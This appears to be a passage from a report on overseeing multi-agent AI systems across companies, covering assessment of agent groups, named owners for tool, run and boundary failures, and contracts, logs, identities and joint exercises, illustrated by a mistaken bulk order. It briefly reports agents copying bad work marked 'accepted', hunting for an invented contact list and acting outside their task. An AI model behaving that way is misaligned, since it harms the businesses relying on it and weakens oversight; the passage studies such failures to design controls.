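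An assessor may not need a large network for this. In many of the experiments, the teammates were only entries in a file that Vaid had prepared. Showing one agent a record of bad work marked "accepted" would have revealed most of the effect with little effort. Assessors still need to test a whole group to find problems that build up over several rounds, such as the search for the invented contact list.

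### Owners for the gaps between teams

When one team's agent sends its output to another team's system, each team may find that its own part is working normally. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, describes one such incident that nobody resolves. The first team sees that its output is within the agreed limits, and the second sees a strange input that it did not produce.

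Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm in a similar way, although it didn't use a language model. Its automated debt-recovery system treated averaged income figures as people's actual fortnightly earnings, and the government raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts.

Iyer's remedy is to name owners for the places where responsibility usually runs out:

- The owner of a tool watches for effects that differ from its description, and can disable it.
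- The owner of an agent's whole sequence of actions watches for steps outside the task, and can stop the run.
- The owner of the boundary, whom both teams appoint, watches for unusual outputs and can order corrections on both sides.

The boundary owner's power to correct both sides matters because withdrawing a faulty model does not undo emails or payments that another team has already sent based on its output.

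Iyer evaluated the proposal with a calculation, describing three types of team in code and scoring how well each could detect, contain and escalate 15 failures. Conventional teams and teams whose staff approved the AI's irreversible actions had no badly covered failures, while teams with autonomous agents had five. When Iyer gave the teams with autonomous agents the three kinds of owner they lacked, none of the failures were badly covered. Iyer has not tested the proposal on working teams.

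This result depends on Iyer's stated assumption that teams with autonomous agents lack such owners. Three senior engineering managers completed a questionnaire and recognised the problems in 90 of 94 ratings. Two wanted receiving systems that could handle uncertain outputs but did not expect this to happen. Answers from three managers cannot show how common the gaps are, or whether a named owner would close them. A large company could test whether boundary owners help by appointing them for some pairs of teams and comparing how long pairs with and without one take to resolve an incident.

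### Contracts, owners, logs, identities and joint exercises

The light-bulb order shows what each of the main remedies can do.

| Remedy | Effect on the order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contract that assigns duties | Defines "quantity", requires a total price and allows time to cancel | Small firms often have to accept the other side's terms |
| Named owner for each agent | Tells the supplier whom to ring about an odd order | The owner may be busy or may have left |
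| Shared logs | Show where 1,200 bulbs became 1,200 boxes | Help mainly after delivery, and may reveal trade secrets |
| Traceable agent identity | Shows which agent placed the order, and for whom | A genuine agent can still order the wrong amount |
| Joint exercise | Can reveal the mismatch before a real order | Needs repeating when either side changes its agent |

Only the contract and the joint exercise would have been likely to prevent the delivery. The contract is cheaper, but software has to enforce its terms. A clause that requires a total price does nothing if the marketplace still accepts orders without one. The companies can also write clauses only about problems they have thought of, whereas an exercise can expose others.

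The other three remedies work best together. An agent's identity is of little use to a supplier unless it leads to a person who can answer questions, and a log is hard to interpret if several agents share one account. Each company can cryptographically sign its part of the log so that later changes can be detected. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that a signature shows the company stands by the record but does not prove that the recorded action took place.

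These measures don't help much when an agent deals with a stranger on the open internet, who has signed no contract and will not join an exercise. A company can set a low spending limit for such deals and have a person approve anything above it.

Regular trading partners could hold a first exercise in an afternoon. The hotel group and the supplier would run ten orders through test systems, one of them in the wrong unit, and record who noticed the mistake and how long it took to cancel the order. They should also shut down the purchasing agent halfway through an order to see whether the supplier would still send the goods.
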